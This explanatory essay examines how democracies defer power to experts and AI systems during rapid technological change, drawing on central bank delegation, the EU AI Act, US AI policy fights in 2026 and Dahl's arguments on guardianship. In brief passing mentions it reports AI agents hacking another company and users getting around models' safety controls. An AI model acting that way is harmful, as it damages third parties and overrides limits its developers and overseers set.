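# How citizens may defer power to experts and AI systems during rapid technological change, and what this risks for democracy

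## What it means for citizens to defer power to experts and AI

Citizens of a democracy rarely decide public questions themselves. They elect representatives, who rely on civil servants, scientists, economists and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) for help with matters that few people have the time or training to judge. Citizens defer power when the adviser's answer becomes the decision. The idea that those who know most should rule goes back at least to Plato, and democracies have practised a mild version of it for as long as they have employed experts. Rapid technological change makes this deference a more pressing issue, because more of public policy now depends on questions that ordinary people cannot follow, and software can analyse many of them in seconds.

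Suppose that a national legislature buys an AI system that forecasts the effects of several drafts of each bill and ranks them. In the first year, members argue with the rankings and sometimes vote against them. The forecasts turn out well, the bills get longer, and by the fifth year the members adopt the top-ranked draft every time. No statute has changed, elections still take place, and any member could vote the other way, but it is hard to say whether the members or the system is governing.

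Parliaments use AI for modest tasks. Nasi (2025), in *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?*, describes software that shows members of the US Congress how a bill would change existing law, a system that processes large volumes of documents in Brazil's lower house, and one that transcribes debates in Estonia. All three leave decisions to the members. Nasi also considers how AI might affect democracy more broadly. It might worsen democracy's current problems or ease some of them. The most extreme possibility is that it might one day replace representative government with another arrangement, such as technocratic rule.

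### The basic terms

Deference means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not any law requires it. Delegation is more formal and means giving another person or body the authority to decide, on terms that the giver can in principle withdraw. The legislators in the example defer but have delegated nothing. This matters because their habit of deferring lacks the written terms that usually come with a delegation.

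Technocracy is government by people who hold power because of their expertise, not because voters elected them. Hardly any state has been a pure technocracy, so writers often use the word for mixtures, such as an elected government that leaves interest rates to economists. Related terms include epistocracy, which gives more political power to those who know more, and algocracy, in which algorithms structure public decisions.

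Accountability means that decision-makers have a duty to explain their decisions and that others have the power to punish or remove those who make them. An adviser can provide the explanation without being subject to that power. If the legislature's system prints a clear explanation beside every ranking, members know the reasons for the ranking but have nobody to punish when those reasons prove wrong.

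### Who receives the power

"Handing power to AI" can describe at least four different transfers, and they call for different remedies.

Human experts are the familiar recipients. They have names and reputations, and a government can usually dismiss them or decline to reappoint them.

Officials' reliance on AI is harder to spot, since the same person still signs the same forms. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, cite a 2024 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which 64 per cent of US federal employees, and 51 per cent of state and local ones, reported using an AI application daily or several times a week. The survey measured use, not deference, so a clerk who has software tidy up a letter counts the same as one who lets it decide a claim. But the figures suggest that many public decisions are now made by officials who regularly use AI. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues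 (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise observe that AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies.

Companies that own AI gain another kind of power. They train the model, decide what it will not do, and can change its behaviour overnight with an update. George and Klaus think this concern is greatest in the United States, where private ownership of AI concentrates "immense power in a few Silicon Valley firms".

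AI systems hold power in a limited but real sense whenever outcomes follow their output and no person seriously reviews it, whether or not the systems want anything.

The imaginary legislature involves most of these at once. Members defer to the ranking, the clerks who write the system's instructions shape what it ranks, and the vendor shapes how it ranks them. A voter who dislikes the result would have trouble knowing whether to demand new members, new clerks, a new vendor or no system at all.

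### Power given and power seized

In the example, the members gave their power away one vote at a time. A faction can also take power without consent, for example by using AI to carry out a coup. These two cases are easy to tell apart, but others are harder to classify, because people who receive power lawfully can use it to make themselves hard to remove.

Political scientists call this democratic erosion: the gradual weakening of elections, rights and checks on rulers, usually by legal steps and without a coup. Hungary is a standard case. Voters brought Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, to power in 2010, when the country was still a liberal democracy. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), his government then removed checks on the executive one after another, lowered the quality of elections and restricted the press. By 2018 Hungary had become what the report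 calls an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom or fairness for them to count as democratic.

Whether citizens can still take back the power they have given to experts and AI systems matters at least as much as how they first gave it.

### Central banks and three tests of delegation

Democracies have long deliberately handed some large decisions to unelected experts. Central banks set interest rates that affect mortgages and business loans, and in many democracies politicians have given up the right to tell them what rate to choose. Whether this is compatible with democracy depends mostly on whether the public or its representatives *set* the goal, can *see* what the experts do, and can *withdraw* the authority.

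In Britain, elected politicians gave experts at the Bank of England control of interest rates, and the public learned of the decision only afterwards. Until 1997 the Bank only advised on rates, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) set them. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) recounts that the Bank pressed for higher rates before the 1997 election and that the Chancellor, Ken Clarke, overruled it more than once. Margaret Thatcher had earlier rejected proposals for independence, which she thought people would see as "an abdication by the Chancellor". Supporters of independence argued that politicians who control rates are tempted to cut them before elections and leave the inflation for afterwards. Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, announced within days of Labour's victory that the Bank would set rates. Labour had kept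 the plan out of its campaign, partly for fear that opponents would present it as a vote for more expensive mortgages. Parliament passed the law the following year.

On the goal, the law is fairly strict. The Bank must maintain price stability, and at least once a year the Treasury must state what that means, at present 2 per cent inflation. Even so, a good deal stays with the experts. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, express the task of the Bank's rate-setting committee as keeping a "loss" as small as possible. For a single period it is:

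(π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²

Here π is inflation and π* the target, while y is the economy's output and y* the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. (The full version adds up the expected losses of all future periods, giving distant ones less weight.) λ is how much the committee cares about lost output relative to missing the inflation target. If λ is 1, a one-point miss on either counts the same; if λ is a quarter, the inflation miss counts four times as much. When energy prices jump, the committee cannot meet both aims, and λ determines how much output it will sacrifice to bring inflation down. The choice of λ is a question of values, and the Treasury's instructions don't specify it. Harrison and Waldron call the instructions an "incomplete contract". Almost any delegation will be incomplete in this way, and an AI system that ranks policies must contain many such weights, whether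 or not anybody chose them deliberately.

Parliament and the public can see a lot of what the Bank does. If inflation strays from the target by a percentage point or more, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining the miss, the remedy and the trade-off with output. The Governor wrote such a letter after inflation reached 3.3 per cent in March 2026 (Bank of England, 2026). Individual members of the committee also report to Parliament. Taylor's *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026), for example, describes how the economy developed over the year. But Salib and Ghazaleh, who work for the Bank, report that a House of Lords committee examined its huge purchases of government bonds in 2021 and found that the Bank had published too little detail for Parliament and the public to hold it to account. They also note that accountability is weaker where a goal has no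 numerical target, as with employment. Most government goals have no such target.

The power to take back authority delegated to experts exists in law. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days, not counting long recesses, and it ends after three months in any case. No government has ever used this power, so it is weak evidence of whether withdrawal works in practice. In New Zealand, elections led to two changes in the central bank's mandate in four years. A Labour government told the bank in 2019 to weigh employment equally with price stability, and a new government reversed this in 2023.

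Other countries drew the terms differently, as a comparison by Salib and Ghazaleh shows.

| Central bank | Who sets the inflation target | Can the executive override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Treasury | Yes, by the Treasury's reserve power |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Minister of Finance | Yes, by the Governor-General's reserve power |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Government and bank together | Yes, by the Treasurer |
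| Bank of Canada | Government and bank together | Yes, by the Finance Minister, with cabinet-level approval |
| European Central Bank | The bank's Governing Council | No |
| Bank of Japan | The bank | No |
| US Federal Reserve | The bank | No |
| People's Bank of China | State Council and bank together | Yes, by the State Council |

In China, the government helps set the central bank's target and can override the bank, but voters cannot remove the government, so its control over the experts does not make the system more democratic. The European Central Bank, by contrast, chooses its own numerical target under a treaty mandate that member states can amend only unanimously. Critics have a point when they say it is further from voters than the Bank of England.

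It also matters who can withdraw the power delegated to experts. President Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (Mueller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court let Cook stay in office while she fought the dismissal, by five votes to four, and held that only Congress could change governors' protection. On the same day, the justices ruled six to three that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will (AP, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026). Although the second ruling can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president but not regulators, a delegation that one person can cancel at will does not protect anyone from the short-term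 politics it was meant to guard against, and it leaves that person with the power the experts used to have. A delegation better meets the test when a representative body can withdraw it publicly.

The imaginary legislature does badly by comparison. Its members never wrote down what "best" should mean, so they did not set the goal. They see the rankings but perhaps not the weights behind them. They can overrule the system at any time, as the Chancellor once overruled the Bank, but they have stopped doing it, and nobody has to write an open letter when a forecast fails. Openly delegating the power by statute would leave them in firmer control than their informal habit of deferring does.

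### The wider decline of democracy

Concerns about citizens deferring power come at a time when democracy is already in decline. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. They write for Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. About 26 per cent of the world's people lived in democracies, down from 50 per cent in 2005. Forty-four countries were moving towards autocracy, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic, down from 27. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies.

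These numbers rest on expert judgement, and some depend heavily on single decisions. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, counts as an electoral autocracy; classifying it as a democracy would raise the democratic share of the world's population to well over 40 per cent. The decline of democracy is harder to dispute, and it has also reached rich and long-established democracies. The V-Dem Institute reports that the United States' liberal democracy score fell by 24 per cent in one year, taking the country from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries.

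This decline has many causes besides AI. The number of countries moving towards autocracy had been rising since the 1990s and peaked at 50 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Elected leaders usually drive the decline by concentrating power in their own hands, using methods that predate AI. Governments censored the media in 32 of the 44 declining countries and repressed civil society in 30. George and Klaus also name economic inequality and polarization as causes, and they cite scholars who consider the disenfranchisement of voters a greater threat to elections than any technology.

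Deference would be another way for the public to lose control, in which citizens or their representatives give it up more or less willingly. This would happen in several stages. First, fast and complicated change has to make public questions so hard to judge that voters and legislators feel pressure to leave them to someone else. They then have to be willing to do so, which is far from certain, since people can feel out of their depth and still refuse to hand over a decision. If they are willing, someone gains power, and it may not be the expert or AI system they had in mind. Finally, the loss of control has to last. If a country can take its decisions back after a bad experience, it has made an ordinary democratic mistake that it can correct at the next election.

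## How fast change weakens elections and legislatures

Elections and legislatures run on fixed schedules, however fast technology changes. Americans elect a House of Representatives every two years and a president every four, and EU citizens elect their Parliament every five. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the speed of politics to that of Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree, and the speed of AI to that of the hobbits trying to rouse him.

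### From fast technology to broad mandates

When a technology changes within one term of office, representatives learn little from the last election about how voters want them to handle it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without a person supervising each step) hacked another company, Hugging Face. Americans who voted for their representatives in November 2024 could not have asked the candidates how they would respond. When WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bills before the House, the House had one working week left before its election break and was unlikely to pass anything substantial in that time.

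A statute also takes so long to write that it often describes the technology of a few years earlier. Legislators know this, so they write laws in less detail. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills on WLRN's list, would let the commerce secretary halt or limit AI work at any company whose conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The phrase can't be very precise because it has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. In practice, the secretary would decide what it means. Voting for such a clause may be sensible, but voters who dislike how the secretary uses it can't easily blame their representative, who approved only the general aim of preventing catastrophes.

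William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) sets out the theory behind this sequence. Scheuerman, a political theorist, starts from the assumptions about time that early modern thinkers built into the separation of powers. Legislatures make general rules for the future, and they were meant to debate them slowly because the rules would bind everyone for years. Courts judge what people have already done. The executive acts in the present, so it is small and quick. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist* that fast decisions in a legislature are "oftener an evil than a benefit", while an executive needs to act quickly.

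This division of labour depends on conditions changing slowly enough for general rules to remain useful. Scheuerman argues that when the economy and technology change faster, statutes lose their value sooner and more of the work falls to the executive, the branch designed to deal with the present. Legislatures delegate that work through vague statutes and let executives use emergency powers, once meant for wars and rebellions, in ordinary economic policy. He objects that rapid change favours the branch that deliberates least, and he does not think the executive's larger role means it decides better. He returns to this theme in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024).

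This theory is easier to illustrate than to test. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on the subject, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen calls the wider theory of social acceleration rich but writes that it "lacks causal and empirical precision". Legislatures can also be slow for reasons other than rapid technological change. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that a US government committee recommended a code of fair practice for personal data in 1973. Congress put it into law the next year, but only for federal agencies, and afterwards passed narrow privacy laws for one industry or scandal at a time. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame decades of deregulation and a belief that technology could only bring progress. Congress had half a century to extend the code to companies, so the speed of technological change is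 a poor explanation for its failure to do so.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union wanted to regulate AI and started early, so its AI Act is a fairer test of how rapid technological change affects a legislature.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position |
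| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the two bodies reach a deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act |
| 6–9 June 2024 | Voters elect a new Parliament |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
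| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the rules for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Start date in the original Act for most high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Latest start date for those rules under the Commission's proposal |

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It classed software that screens job applicants as high-risk, for example, but not spam filters. This made sense in 2021, but the model behind ChatGPT has no single intended use and can both screen applicants and write poems. National governments had begun to add a clause on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, but left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later. Parliament then added duties for the makers of such models to its own version, and negotiators argued over them until the last days of the talks. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply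 two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

The EU's AI Act left others to decide much of what its rules for general-purpose AI models require. The makers of the most powerful models have extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can change that number on its own unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. Independent experts wrote the code of practice that explains how a company can comply. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

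The members who negotiated the Act won their seats in 2019, and the public elected their successors in June 2024, before any of it applied. Voters who wanted to reward or punish them for the law therefore had no results to judge it by.

The proposed postponement complicates Scheuerman's account because the unelected experts were late as well. Companies had lobbied for more time, but the Commission's main reason was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would need to follow. Under its proposal, most of the high-risk rules could start more than six and a half years after the first draft, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices could wait until August 2028. An executive can issue an order quickly, but it has no such advantage in writing detailed technical rules.

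### A bill and a letter

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by letter. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the draft as the first comprehensive federal regime for AI. Its sponsors split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

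Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. The department relied on export-control law, including a 2018 statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. These rules probably do not cover such access. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that someone who types a question into a chatbot never receives the model itself.

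The department did not publish the order or its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no rule required them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The department had already lifted the order by another letter on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

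Congress wrote a broad phrase in 2018, and eight years later officials used it to take two products off the world market for 18 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less accountable and less stable than a statute. The government had a reason to act, because there were reports that users could get around the models' safety controls. But as Just Security observes, without wider safety rules the department may have had no tool except one-off private orders. Without a law, the government still had plenty of power over AI companies but no settled way to use it.

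### Who would set the pace of AI

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that builds better AI. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, or say who should order one or who could cancel it. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that democratic processes should set the pace but cannot while the public lacks information about what the companies are doing. By one count, the signers made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

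The first formal response left the decisions with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord under which each company would monitor its own models, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of its board oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, so neither an auditor nor a voter could use it to overrule a company that ignored it.

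Amodei, one of the six, wants more than that. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability levels that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures for these levels.

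Under this plan, an agency decides. Courts could presumably review its orders and Congress could change the law. The president could probably overrule the agency by dismissing its head. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, asks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough.

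Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published a different proposal on the same day, 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise in stages, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better.

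They write that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "society must answer", but they don't say who would answer it or who could overrule a company that disagreed. Few voters could say how low a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, should be allowed to go. Whoever sets that limit would be making a value judgment in technical terms, much as the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does when it weighs inflation against output.

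David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", rejects the whole approach and accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes his October 2025 remark about the company's "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called the idea of testing models before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026), he made the same charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan.

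Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Companies would set the pace, and courts could punish them after something went wrong. This would leave oversight to the courts, which in Scheuerman's terms are the backward-looking branch. Liability works tolerably well for faulty appliances, but a court can do little about a catastrophe after it has happened.

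Some evidence supports his charge. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, let companies pay the evaluators who check them, and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. Amodei's published plan is stricter than the draft and would apply only to the leading companies, which weakens the claim that it would crush small rivals. But the differences between the two documents are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the law.

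Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress itself to ban "superintelligence" permanently, so that only a later Congress could lift the ban. This would leave an agency much less to decide, although someone would still have to judge whether a particular system met the definition.

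### What voters did in November 2026

Voters had a say about AI before the November proposals came out. On 3 November, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported the results in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. AI was also an issue in the congressional elections, where candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

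This is evidence against the idea that fast change makes people give up on politics. The voters' views were also similar to wider public opinion. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois all passed safety laws for the leading AI developers while Congress was still drafting legislation.

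But data centres are unusually easy to vote on. They take years to plan and build, they stand in a particular town, and people can see their effect on water and electricity bills without knowing how an AI model works. A company that loses one vote can build elsewhere, and none of these measures decided what companies may train or release. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the news publication Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The public's wish for control seems strong enough, but fast change makes it harder to turn that wish into national law.

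### Whether standing rules can keep up

A legislature that can't keep pace with events can still decide in advance what should happen when they occur. Parliament did so when it set the Bank of England's goal and left interest rates to the Bank. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), an opinion piece in Colorado Politics, recommends a similar approach to AI. It accepts that Congress will never write technical requirements fast enough, so it would have Congress set lasting principles and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, work out the tests.

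This is sensible, but it could also describe the broad mandate that causes the trouble, depending on how much the legislature decides before it delegates the rest. "Safeguards should scale with risk", a principle from the same article, decides very little. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is much more specific and is easy to check, but it will become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Amodei's 90-day waiting period would probably stay useful for longer. It is also easy to check, and it slows the technology down to a speed that institutions can manage, although an agency would still have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger it.

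Another solution is to let the executive act first and require the legislature to confirm the decision afterward. In Britain, for example, Parliament has 28 days to confirm the Treasury's use of its reserve power over the Bank of England. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date, work similarly. A 28-day deadline would not have done much about the Commerce Department's order, which lasted only 18 days. Requiring the department to publish the order and its reasons immediately would have been more useful, because Congress and the public could have debated the order while it was in force.

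Some may also suspect that people claim urgency because they want to act without constraints. The June order raises this suspicion. The department cited national security, while Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Without published reasons, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the danger was real and the parties dealt with it quickly, or whether it was never that urgent.

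Opponents of regulation also cite urgency. "China's gonna win if we do this," Sacks said of testing models before release, and if he is right, the companies must be left alone. Amodei argues similarly against a pause, saying authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yet he and the employees who signed the July letter also cite urgency as a reason to restrict their own companies, so the suspicion can't be right about everyone. A proposal is easier to trust if it would bind the person making it and if someone else could end the arrangement. Amodei's published plan does reasonably well on both counts, while the Commerce Department's order left the department free to start and stop as it liked.

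Legislative delay can also leave decisions to AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. That may be true, but in the same month OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and in November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Both decisions may have been good, but voters and legislators had no part in them.

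## Why complexity and secrecy favour rule by experts

Even with plenty of time, legislators would have found it hard to judge those two delays. They would have needed to know what unreleased models could do, which few outsiders had the training to assess and even fewer had permission to see. Study can overcome complexity, at least in principle, but it doesn't give people access to secret information. When a question is both complex and secret, it starts to sound reasonable that the people who understand it should decide it for everyone else, which is one of the oldest arguments against democracy.

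### The case for guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl was a democrat who thought this argument deserved a proper answer. He called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and tested the idea on nuclear weapons in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Santiago and drew from the book, begins with problems few voters can follow, such as nuclear waste, reactor safety and DNA research. Dahl thought nuclear weapons policy was as complex as any of these and more consequential. The argument for guardianship is that specialists should decide such matters because they understand them much better than voters do.

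True guardians would need technical knowledge, which Dahl calls instrumental, to predict what each policy would do, and moral knowledge to tell which results are worth having. They would also need virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue the public good ahead of their own. Dahl finds the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. He doesn't think its use by brutal regimes refutes it, since democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their worst users.

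Dahl's main reply is that much of nuclear policy isn't technical. Policymakers must decide whether it is ever right to start a nuclear war, or to threaten one in order to prevent it, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. America's Catholic bishops had raised such questions in a pastoral letter in 1983, and Dahl notes that even their harshest critics accepted that the decisions required moral judgement. A weapons engineer can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but can't work out from that estimate whether threatening to kill them is justified. Dahl sees no reason to think that the officials who made nuclear policy were especially good at moral judgement, and he suspects that their work may have made them worse at it.

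Uncertainty makes the experts' advantage smaller still. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the decision depends on how willing someone is to gamble with lives. Most people choose the certain programme when the options are described as lives saved, then switch to the gamble when the same options are described as deaths. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. Real policies are harder to choose between because the probabilities are often guesses.

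Dahl also doubts that experts know enough about means. Specialists have to be narrow, and no single science covers everything a government needs to know. He suggests testing anyone who claims otherwise by having them propose policies in a dozen fields and asking experts in each field to mark the answers. Experts also rely on untested assumptions about how the world usually behaves. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics said the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. By the time of Dahl's lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to one warhead per missile. The briefcase containing the president's launch codes is a smaller example. The official who looked after it from the Johnson to the Carter administrations later wrote that no president could open it.

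AI weakens part of this reply. A current AI model could attempt all of Dahl's dozen fields in an afternoon and would probably do better than any one human specialist, so his objection about narrowness applies less to AI. His point about ends holds up better. Even if a model forecast the deaths under every policy, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept for how much freedom. An AI might also become wise about ends, but the public would have trouble telling, because there are no agreed answers to check its judgments against.

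Virtue is the last requirement, and here Dahl separates delegated authority from what he calls alienated authority. People who delegate can take the power back, as Parliament could from the Bank of England. People who accept guardians give it up for good, and their only recourse is revolution. He adds that authoritarian regimes have long claimed to be guardians of the common good, yet none has found a satisfactory way to select and train such rulers or to remove the ones who turn out badly. (Whether superior knowledge would give anyone a right to rule even if these problems went away, which the philosopher David Estlund denies, is a separate question.)

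A good objection to this argument is that even if experts are unqualified to rule, an uninformed public may be unqualified too. Dahl argues that the moral and factual parts of nuclear policy are intertwined. If so, voters who don't understand the facts will also handle the moral part badly, since nobody can sensibly say how much risk of war is acceptable without some idea of how large the risk is.

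### Citizens chosen by lot

Dahl's answer to this objection was to choose ordinary citizens at random and give them the time and help to study one issue properly. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he described a panel of perhaps a thousand people who would deliberate for about a year. They could hold hearings, commission research and take advice from specialists before announcing their decision. Dahl wanted such panels to work alongside elected legislatures, not replace them. Many citizens' assemblies today use a smaller version of this idea.

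The random draw keeps the panel's values close to the public's, and a year of study removes much of its members' ignorance. The specialists explain the likely consequences and the citizens decide which they prefer, a division of labour that follows from Dahl's argument. But the panel depends on whoever chooses the specialists, and it copes much better with complexity than with secrecy. A thousand people can learn a fair amount about missiles in a year, but no government would show them its war plans.

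### What nuclear weapons did to democratic control

As early as 1953, Dahl argued in the essay "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process" that the normal political process was not working for atomic policy. A very small group made the important decisions, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from learning enough to object.

Some of this was unavoidable and some was a choice. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren distinguishes between limits that come from the weapons and limits that come from ideas about how to use them.

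| Limit on public control | Where it comes from | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| One leader decides whether to launch | Strategy | Wider consultation before a first strike; slower retaliation |
| Voters can't know whether a leader would really launch | Strategy | Trusting that the weapons deter merely by existing |
| Governments hide costs, risks and accidents | Strategy | Keeping only specific technical details secret |
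| Nobody can stop a nuclear war once it starts | The weapons' speed | Nothing short of disarmament |
| Courts, parliaments and voters may not survive to hold anyone responsible | The weapons' destructiveness | Nothing short of disarmament |
| People in other countries bear the risk but have no vote | The weapons' global reach | Disarmament, or a world government |

Van Buuren points out that retaliation is the only use of nuclear weapons that may have to be decided in the minutes before missiles arrive. This urgency is the usual argument for letting one person decide. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult some legislators. Even retaliation can wait if the weapons are on submarines that an enemy cannot find, and India has chosen to plan for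 a delay. But if a country waits, the first strike may kill its elected leaders and leave the decision to military officers. The wish to have an elected person decide is therefore part of the reason the decision is too fast for anyone else to be involved.

Bluffing causes a different problem. Suppose most voters want their country to threaten nuclear retaliation but never to carry it out. A candidate who promised this would ruin the threat, so candidates have to threaten retaliation whether or not they would carry it out, and voters cannot tell which kind they are electing.

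Secrecy also tends to spread, because nobody knows how much of it is enough. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time the people responsible have usually left office or died. Officials who decide what to hide can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and van Buuren cites accidents that the American government denied and costs that it greatly understated.

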